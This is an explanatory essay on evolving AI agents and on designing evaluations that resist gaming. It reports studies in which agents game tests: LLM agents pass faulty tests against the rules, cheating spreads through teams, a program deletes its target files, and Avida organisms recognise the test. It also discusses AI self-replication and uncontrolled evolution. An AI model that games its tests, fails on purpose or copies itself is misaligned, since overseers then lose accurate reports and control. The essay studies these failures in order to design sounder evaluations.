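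This conclusion depends on the two traits being independent. If a program had to give up some capability in order to deceive evaluators, the program with the highest total might not be the most deceptive one. Harris suggests that objective, automated criteria would remove the selection for deceiving people, although they would not stop reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The deleted target files show how an automated test can fail.

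Harris's model uses a fixed fitness function. B overtakes A because of what it designs, not because either program changes the other's environment. The model leaves out communication between AIs and strategic interaction between lineages, and neither the programs nor the people adjust their behaviour to what they observe. So it cannot show what would happen if one program's success changed how other programs behaved.

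### Cheating that spreads through a group

Communication between agents can matter a great deal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the supplied tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report that the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it broke the rule to pass the faulty test.

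Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In other runs, agents worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' previous submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of these agents, 94 per cent cheated when the file contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work.

Anyone who had tested these agents one at a time would have expected almost all of them to follow the rule in a team. Testing them singly could also rank different models wrongly. In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

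| Model | Cheated with none in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

When no accepted cheat was visible, gpt-4.1 looked at least as reliable as gpt-5.6-terra. The gap of 8 percentage points could be due to chance, because each group had only 78 agents. Once the record contained one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated much more often than gpt-5.6-terra, and that difference is too large to attribute to chance.

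The first figure for gpt-5.6-luna is far above 7 per cent, probably because of a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Even a test of single agents can therefore give very different results depending on how it describes the grading.

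Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating therefore does not inevitably spread among language models, and a forecast for a group has to account for which models are in it.

Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them a method that works. The evidence partly supports both explanations. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, although the displayed code was the same. But many agents copied cheats without any sign of approval. In an experiment where another AI reviewed the submissions, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

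In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading. Vaid attached no labels to the submissions in these networks. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the following three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

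This is social influence rather than evolution, because the agents did not reproduce and the models' weights never changed. The cheating also carried over only weakly to new tasks in most settings. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with a baseline of 32 per cent. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, barely above the baseline. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

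The study is still relevant to fixed scores, because testing one agent alone left out the most important part of its environment. When an agent got a cheat accepted, it changed what its teammates saw and therefore how they behaved. The effect resembles frequency dependence, since an agent's behaviour depended on how many others had already cheated. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages cannot be applied to other kinds of work.

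### Who controls selection?

If AI systems did begin to evolve in the full sense, much would depend on who or what selected them. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and no one controls it, as in Tierra. They warn that AI development is moving towards ecosystem scenarios, and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example.

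The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which develops an argument from his 2025 paper with Simon Friederich. That paper likens breeding to domestication and uncontrolled evolution to animals going feral. People chose the benchmarks that determine which agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine reproduce, and no agent reproduces outside the system. Boudry therefore considers it still a case of domestication, like the rest of today's AI. A shorter version appeared as a letter in *PNAS* in July 2026.

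Zhang and colleagues' description supports Boudry on this example, since the rules of selection were fixed and the agents could not change them. But an experimenter who controls which organisms reproduce may still not control what evolves. Ofria decided which Avida mutants to remove, and the population still evolved the faster replication that removing them was supposed to prevent.

The two sides also disagree about the comparison with farm animals. Müller and colleagues object that breeders selected for traits such as coat colour or milk, which had little effect on whether people could control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could erode the advantage that gives people control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that a system can become skilled at a narrow task without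 developing a drive to escape, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can write code and use other computers.

Many people can now copy and modify openly available models, and Müller and colleagues argue that this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Platforms may favour systems that hold users' attention, and attackers may favour systems that evade filters. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, but regards the process as breeding by many people, much as countless farmers once bred crops without a central plan. Even if people make every choice, forecasts can't rely on a single fitness function, because thousands of people are selecting with different aims, and those aims may change in response to the systems they use.

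In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

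Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders have nearly always selected by outward traits, without understanding what produced them. Boudry also argues that deception gives a deployed language model no evolutionary advantage, because its future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone. That argument would not hold in the case Harris models, where a program that deceives an evaluator leaves more descendants. Whether Boudry is right about present systems therefore depends partly on how developers choose which systems to build on.

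Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties that together make evolution possible. Applied to the Darwin Gödel Machine, they give a mixed result:

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Creating new copies autonomously | No, the surrounding software decides when an agent reproduces |
| Passing on changes | Yes, in the agent's code |
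| Producing variation | Yes, agents rewrite their code |
| Selection | Yes, by benchmarks that people chose |
| Access to the outside world | Limited, because agents run in isolation |

These checks can show that a system contains an evolutionary loop, but showing who controls it requires further evidence. Boudry's position would be stronger if AI systems' inherited traits reliably followed changes in what people selected for, and if variants that people rejected stopped leaving descendants. Boudry points out that developers retrain models that appear deceptive and that newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Better scores are weak evidence, since a model might behave differently when tested, as Ofria's organisms did. Observations of the models in ordinary use would be more convincing.

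An AI system that copies itself once shows that it can replicate, but not that selection is occurring, as the ecosystem scenario requires. Stronger evidence would be a population of copies that persists without anyone choosing to run it, in which some variants spread faster because of inherited differences. The clearest sign would be a trait that became more common while people were trying to remove it. Müller and colleagues expect this whenever containment is not fully effective, for the same reason that antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that feral systems would evolve this way, but expects defenders to adapt too, as they have with computer viruses. Both would ban the release of self-replicating agents.

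## How should evaluation environments be built for evolving agents?

An evaluation environment is the setting in which an experimenter tests candidates, either to select them or to predict how they will behave. A fixed test is the easiest to build, so it makes sense to check first whether one is good enough.

### When a fixed test is enough

A fixed test works if the agents cannot change anything it measures. Suppose programs evolve to sort lists, and a grader they cannot alter checks the results. A program that sorts correctly today will still do so no matter how the rest of the population evolves.

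A fixed test can also work when agents change their environment, if all their effects reduce to one shared quantity, as the optimisation theorem requires. But the experimenter has to run the test at the right level of that quantity. In the earlier contest for one resource, type A grew at the rate 2*R* − 1 and type B at 1.5*R* − 0.6. These rates are equal when *R* is 0.8, so a test with more of the resource favours A and a test with less favours B. Either type would deplete the resource to 0.5 or below, so B is the right answer, and a test at *R* = 0.6 would have correctly favoured it.

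Metz and colleagues state exactly when selection simply maximises the growth rate in a test environment *E*₀. The growth rate *r* of a type with traits *X* in any environment *E* must have the form

*r*(*X*, *E*) = α(*r*(*X*, *E*₀), *E*),

where α increases with its first argument. In other words, a type that grows faster than another in the test must grow faster in every other environment too.

An experimenter can check whether a single fitness score is enough by ranking the candidates in several environments that the population might produce. If two candidates swap places, testing in one environment is not enough. A more thorough check is to let a population of each type settle, then add a few organisms of one other type, with a separate run for each pairing. Ten candidates require 90 runs. If a single score can predict the winners, exactly one member of each pair can invade the other,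 ties aside, and there are no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Metz and colleagues proved the theorem behind this check, but its use in designing tests is an inference. Even if all ten candidates fit the pattern, an eleventh that evolves later could change the environment in some new way.

### Test each type when it is rare and when it is common

Suppose that a new type's growth advantage over the established type is 0.10 − 0.25*p*, where *p* is the new type's share of the population. Three experimenters each run one test, at different shares:

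| Share in the test | Advantage | Forecast from this test alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.0975 | The new type takes over |
| 50% | −0.025 | It slowly dies out |
| 90% | −0.125 | It dies out quickly |

All three forecasts are wrong, although the measurements are correct. The new type's advantage is zero when its share, *p*, is 0.10/0.25, or 40 per cent. The new type spreads below that share and declines above it, so its share settles at 40 per cent. The share changes at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)(0.10 − 0.25*p*), so a type that starts at 1 per cent needs about 95 units of time to reach 39 per cent.

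To run the test properly, the experimenter first lets the established type settle, so that its effects on the environment have time to build up. The next step is to add the newcomer at about 1 per cent and measure how the shares change. The experimenter then repeats the test with the roles reversed. The two results point to one of four outcomes:

| Newcomer's advantage when rare | Newcomer's advantage when common | Likely outcome |
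|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The newcomer takes over |
| Positive | Negative | Both types persist |
| Negative | Positive | Whichever type starts common enough wins |
| Negative | Negative | The newcomer dies out |

This assumes that the advantage changes sign at most once between the two tests. A third test at an intermediate share can reveal some exceptions, and it helps to estimate the share at which the advantage is zero. In the example, a straight line through any two of the results puts that share at 40 per cent, but a real type's advantage may not be linear.

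The main drawback is that the experimenter must repeat each test several times. In a population of 3,600 organisms, a disadvantage of 0.025 at a share of 50 per cent lowers that share by about 0.6 percentage points in a generation. If parents are chosen at random apart from this disadvantage, chance alone typically moves the share by about 0.8 points. The experimenter would need about eight one-generation runs to distinguish the disadvantage from chance, and about twelve to detect the advantage at a share of 1 per cent. Longer runs give a clearer signal, but they also let the share move away from the value the experimenter meant to test.

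Chow and colleagues ran the half of this test in which the candidate is rare, and showed that a scarce species in Avida could recover. Vaid similarly compared how language models behave alone and among cheats, but did not test reproduction. The recommendation to routinely test every candidate at several shares of the population is inferred from invasion theory.

### How relative scores mislead

When opponents evolve too, a candidate's score can rise or fall without any change in its ability. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, defined three "number games" to study this problem. Each individual is a number or a list of numbers, so an observer always knows its true ability, but evolution uses only the results of contests between individuals.

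Richter (2014), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, calls the true value objective fitness and the contest score subjective fitness. In the simplest game, an individual *x* meets μ opponents, and its subjective fitness is

(1/μ) Σ score(*x*, *s*ᵢ),

where the score is 1 if *x* has a higher true value than opponent *s*ᵢ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that an individual meets four opponents at three different times:

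| Individual's true value | Opponents' true values | Subjective fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20, 30, 50, 70 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 70, 85, 90, 95 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 10, 20, 30, 35 | 1.00 |

The individual improves by 20 points between the first and second contests, but its score falls by two thirds. By the third contest it has a perfect score, even though it is worse than ever.

Richter points out that the two kinds of fitness converge if the sample is large and the opponents' true values are evenly spread. When opponents are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an individual with a true value of 0.7 beats 70 per cent of them. If they all fall between 0.6 and 0.8, the same individual beats only half, and any individual below 0.6 scores zero. An experimenter should therefore choose opponents across the whole range of ability, which is difficult when nobody knows their true values.

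Noble's university lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes two populations of 25 that evolved in such a game, with true values from 0 to 100. When each individual met 15 opponents, both populations reached the maximum. When each met only one, the populations periodically "disengaged". If one population gets so far ahead that it wins every contest, all its members score 1 and all their opponents score 0, so selection can't distinguish the better members of either population from the worse.

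One remedy is to give the highest reward to opponents that beat some agents rather than all of them, much as a good exam question separates strong students from weak ones. In Noble's example, the opponents are parasites that test a population of hosts. Noble reports that simulations with reduced parasite "virulence" show less disengagement.

The other two games use lists of ten numbers. In one, the place where two individuals differ most decides the contest. An all-rounder with ten 5s totals 50, but it loses to a specialist with one 9 and nine 2s, which totals only 27. The specialist wins because the largest difference is between its 9 and the all-rounder's 5. The populations specialised in a few places at a time, and no true generalists evolved.

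In the other, the place where two individuals are most similar decides the contest. A version with two numbers is enough to show the effect:

| Champion | Total | How it beats the previous champion |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 14 | – |
| (2, 9) | 11 | The second numbers are closer, and 9 is higher than 8 |
| (3, 7) | 10 | The first numbers are closer, and 3 is higher than 2 |

Each new champion beats the last, but the total falls from 14 to 10. The first champion would beat the third, so the three form a cycle, like programs A, B and C earlier. According to Noble, selection in the full game can lower true quality, and random drift does not explain the fall.

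Noble suggests treating each opponent as a separate dimension of success instead of averaging results across opponents. This method, called Pareto selection, keeps a strategy unless another does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. In Noble's example with four strategies, A has the highest average but loses to D. Pareto selection keeps both because each does better than the other against some opponents. In a 2001 experiment by Noble and Watson, it produced better poker strategies than a standard coevolutionary algorithm. The method requires the result of every strategy against every other, so in practice the software compares only the strategies in the current generation.

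### Tournaments and archives

Real tasks usually lack the known true value that number games have. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed comparing generations directly by testing current individuals against their opponents' ancestors. If a predator at generation 80 catches prey from generation 80 but not from generation 20, it has lost an old skill. Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament, which they used to test the cycling robots, also includes opponents from later generations.

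A full tournament over 100 generations, with one champion per generation on each side, takes 10,000 pairings. Testing every tenth generation takes only 100 pairings but can miss a short cycle. Both methods detect cycles after they happen but don't prevent them.

Rosin and Belew's 1997 "hall of fame" stores the best individual from each generation and draws opponents from this archive at random, so a strategy that beats only the latest opponents scores badly. But the newest opponents have less influence on selection as the archive grows. If the software draws ten opponents from an archive of 1,000 generations, the newest opponent has a 1 per cent chance of appearing, and about half of those drawn come from the first 500 generations.

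*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compares this method with three successors, using simulated predator and prey robots. Each method ran ten times, for 75 billion evaluation steps per run. The best robots from all the runs then played each other, 40 predators against 40 prey. A predator's performance depends on how soon it catches the prey, and the prey's performance is 1 minus the predator's.

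| Method | How it chooses opponents or keeps changes | Average performance of predators | Average performance of prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Draws past champions at random | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | Limits the archive to 25,000 and removes weaker opponents | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive* | Fills one shared archive from ten separate populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | Keeps new versions that do well against the whole opposing population | 0.57 | 0.72 |

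The Generalist method has no archive. It copies 10 of its 80 parents and evolves the copies for 20 generations against 10 strong opponents. The copies then face all 80 opponents, including those they did not train against, and replace the worst parents only if they outperform them. This extends Simione and Nolfi's earlier approach.

All four methods led to progress in the long run, but only the Generalist method improved the robots at every stage. Its best predators still had weaknesses. One that was generally effective spun harmlessly in place when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it.

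This is good evidence that the choice of opponents affects lasting progress, although it comes from a single task. Giving robots random opponents is simpler and prevents them from adapting to a few familiar ones. But random opponents never get stronger, and an earlier study found that using them produced considerably weaker agents than using an archive did.

*A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) proves that one coevolutionary algorithm finds an optimal strategy with high probability in any impartial combinatorial game. In these games, such as Nim, both players always have the same moves available. The paper also gives an upper limit on the algorithm's runtime, and for many games this limit grows fairly slowly with the number of positions. But an optimal strategy in Nim stays optimal whatever the opponents do, whereas a host that resists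 the current parasites may not resist those that evolve later.

### Do not let duplicates decide the ranking

An average over opponents also depends on which opponents the tester includes. In the three-program cycle, A, B and C each average 0.5. If the tester adds a copy of B, A gets another win and C gets another loss. A's average rises to 0.625 and C's falls to 0.375, although no program has changed.

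David Balduzzi and colleagues introduced Nash averaging in 2018 to prevent this. It finds a mixture of programs that no program can beat on average, and if there are several, it uses the most even one. Here the mixture is one third A, one third C, and one sixth each for B and its copy. Every program scores 0.5 against this mixture, as it did before the copy was added. Ten more copies would only divide B's third further.

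This protection against duplicates is mathematically guaranteed, but the method needs results for every pair of programs. A hundred programs form 4,950 pairs, and each pair may need many matches.

Nash averaging is also unsuited to forecasting because it ignores copies of an agent. Ignoring them is right when ranking general ability, but a forecaster has to count them. If half of the living population consists of copies of B, A has more easy wins and will spread.

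### Test agents in unfamiliar populations

Agents that evolve or learn together can come to depend on each other's habits. Melting Pot, which Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, tests for this in agents that learn by trial and error. The agents under test first learn among themselves, then play a game, such as sharing a resource, with a separately trained "background" population they have not met before. They are the majority in some games and the minority in others, so the design includes a version of the rare-and-common test.

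Leibo and colleagues tested agents alongside unfamiliar ones and found weaknesses that had not appeared in their performance during training. The varied background populations must be created in advance, and they don't learn during the test. The test can therefore show how an agent performs when it first meets strangers, but not what happens once they start to adapt to it.

Current experiments also test agents in unfamiliar populations. The 2025 comparison of predator and prey robots used opponents from independent runs, because a robot may do well against its own lineage's opponents for reasons that do not apply elsewhere. Vaid's 2026 experiments put a language model's agents beside work that contained an accepted cheat. Both revealed differences that a test in the familiar setting would have missed. Testing in unfamiliar populations is therefore one of the better-supported recommendations,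 but how well it works depends on which populations the tester chooses.

### Let environments evolve too

Environments can also become harder as agents improve. In 2019, Rui Wang and colleagues introduced POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, in which simulated two-legged walkers learned to cross obstacle courses. The software paired each course with a walker and repeatedly altered the courses by adding gaps, stumps or rougher ground. It kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers. It also replaced a course's walker whenever a walker from another course did better there.

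POET produced walkers that could solve some courses that walkers trained directly on those courses could not. Training only on the harder course worked poorly because useful skills often developed on other courses. But the software changed the courses, and the walkers affected only which ones it kept. POET varies the test to suit the agents but does not let them build or destroy anything in it.

In a recent test, Sharma evolved agents together with their environments in the fifth version of Genesis. Over 5,000 generations, the networks that controlled the agents grew from about 52 nodes to 467, and the environments became more varied. Sharma then ran an early agent and a late one in 30 of these environments, using a measure from a later version of POET. Sharma ranked the environments by each agent's performance, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.43, so where one agent did well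 only roughly predicted where the other would.

That result supports testing agents in many environments, but it doesn't show that the late agent was better. Sharma therefore also used one fixed reference environment, where the late agent scored 1.21 for energy efficiency and the early agent scored 1.02. When Sharma reran evolution with a limit of 52 nodes, progress stopped at generation 1,200. All these tests used a single random seed, so another run might give different results.

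If the evolving environments become harder while the agents improve, the average score may not change, much as in the number games. The fixed reference environment makes scores from different dates comparable, although it can't show how agents would do in conditions they have since created.

### What selection by survival leaves uncontrolled

*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, January 2026) proposes removing the designer's score altogether, so that a self-training language model learns only from actions that help it survive in its environment. In the experiment, survival meant having storage space, because a system with more space can keep more copies of itself and its training data.

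They started with three copies of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small language model. Each worked inside a simulated network of Linux machines and repeated the same cycle:

1. It explored the system and proposed ways to free storage space.
2. It wrote code to carry out a proposal, with up to three attempts to correct errors.
3. The software measured the change in available space.
4. If the space had increased, the software kept the whole sequence of prompts and replies as training data.

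After each run had produced about 4,500 rows of data, the researchers trained a new version of the model. The three lineages, which they named Terese, Miri and Katalin, used the same procedure at first and later learned from different parts of their history. Separate trials measured how much space each version took over per run:

| Lineage | Later training data | First version | Thirteenth version |
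|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | All earlier runs | 5.2 GB | 25.6 GB |
| Miri | The three most recent runs | 5.7 GB | 14.9 GB |
| Katalin | The three best earlier runs | 7.3 GB | 9.5 GB |

Katalin reached 19.1 GB by its ninth version, then collapsed. Dodgson and colleagues think its training data mixed strategies that had worked at different times and did not fit together. But there was only one lineage of each kind, so the collapse may also have been bad luck.

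The experiment shows that a model can improve by learning from the measured effects of its actions. But freed storage is itself a proxy, so Dodgson and colleagues' further claim that this kind of selection makes "proxy optimisation impossible" is doubtful. The researchers prompted the model to free space, chose to measure the space it freed, and decided when to train the next version. The amount of free space did not itself determine whether a model survived or was copied.

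The design also protected the models from some of the consequences of their actions. When a model damaged the simulated system so badly that it stopped working, the software built a new one. A strategy that freed space at first but later ruined the system could therefore still become training data. Without resets, the same strategy might wipe out the lineage, as overuse of a single niche did in Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's simulations. Dodgson and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that selection cannot distinguish a robust strategy from one that works only in current conditions.

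The models may also have learned to exploit the procedure. As Terese improved, the share of its code that ran successfully rose from 21 to 85 per cent, but from the sixth version on, it never succeeded at the first attempt while generating training data. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that the models learned to fail on purpose, because an error message gave them information and another chance to explore. But the software kept every step of a successful sequence, including the failed attempts, so training may instead have taught the models to repeat the errors. The pattern was less consistent in the separate trials, where Terese's eleventh version succeeded at the first attempt 35 per cent of the time.

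The experiment needs comparison lineages to show what selection by survival contributes. One lineage could train on runs picked at random from those whose code worked. After Terese's first round of training, its space per run more than tripled and the share of its code that ran rose from 21 to 77 per cent, so much of the gain in space may have come from learning to write code that worked in this setting. Another lineage could train on runs selected by an ordinary score, such as the number of tasks completed. Without these comparisons, the claim that survival is a better criterion remains an inference.

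Selection by survival also doesn't control what else the agents do. A model can free space by deleting unused files or by deleting somebody's work, and the measurement doesn't distinguish between them. An experimenter who cares about the difference has to build consequences for it into the environment or test for it separately.

### Log the environment and run sham controls

An experimenter can find out whether agents' effects on their environment matter by recording the environment as well as the agents. The log should include whatever the agents can change, such as resource levels, the shares of different types and their positions. Recording at intervals reduces the storage and measurement time needed. This recommendation follows from the models of ecological inheritance, in which populations of identical organisms evolved differently because of their histories.

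Researchers can also use a log to work out why an experiment found nothing. Sharma's sham-controlled experiment is informative only because measurements showed that the secreted chemical had built up in the real runs. If the chemical had been absent from those runs too, the experiment would not have tested niche construction.

In the sham runs, each secretion still used 0.05 units of an agent's energy. If Sharma had switched secretion off, the agents would have had more energy, and that alone could have caused any difference.

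Further kinds of run can separate other effects:

| Run | Agents pay the cost | What happens to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Yes | It changes in response to the agents |
| Sham | Yes | The agents' change has no effect |
| Switched off | No | The agents' change has no effect |
| Replayed | Yes | It changes as it did in an earlier run |

Comparing real runs with sham runs shows the effect of the changed environment, and comparing sham runs with switched-off ones shows the effect of the penalty agents incur for modifying it. Comparing real runs with replayed ones shows whether it matters that the environment responds to the current agents. Sharma used real and sham runs, and Zaman and colleagues replayed parasites in Avida. Combining all four kinds of run is an untested proposal, and it requires four times as many runs as the real condition alone.

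The number of runs limits what such a comparison can detect. Sharma counts 1,000,000 generations in total, but generations within a run depend on each other, so the comparison has only 20 independent results. An experiment with ten runs per side can reliably detect only differences at least about 1.3 times as large as the usual variation between runs. It can rule out a large effect but could easily miss a modest one.

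### Keep some tests out of the agents' reach

Agents should not be able to edit the tests, the correct answers or the recorded scores. The grader can run in a separate process and receive only a copy of each agent's output. This would have stopped the program that deleted its target files, but not the Avida organisms that recognised the test from its inputs, so tests should also resemble ordinary conditions. Matching the inputs was not enough in Ofria's experiment, so experimenters should also compare test results with what agents do outside the test.

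Experimenters should also keep some tests out of selection. Suppose that 20 agents each have a true success rate of 50 per cent and take a test of 100 problems. The best of them will score about 59 per cent on average, purely by luck. An experimenter who selects that agent and reports its score will overstate its true success rate by about 9 points. On a test that played no part in the selection, the agent would score about 50 per cent.

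Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they evolved coding agents on SWE-bench and then tested them on Polyglot. Such a test stays independent only as long as nobody uses it to choose parents. If an experimenter drops the lineages that do badly on it, the test becomes part of the selection environment, even though the agents have never seen it. The experimenter therefore has to keep several tests in reserve and replace each one after using it for selection.

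Reserve tests also become outdated if agents change their environment. Even a secure test from generation 1 may measure performance with resources or opponents that no longer exist. Experimenters can keep the old test to compare generations, and make new tests from recent states of the environment to forecast what comes next. As with replays, each new test should start from a complete saved state, and experimenters should set some states aside before seeing how agents perform in them.
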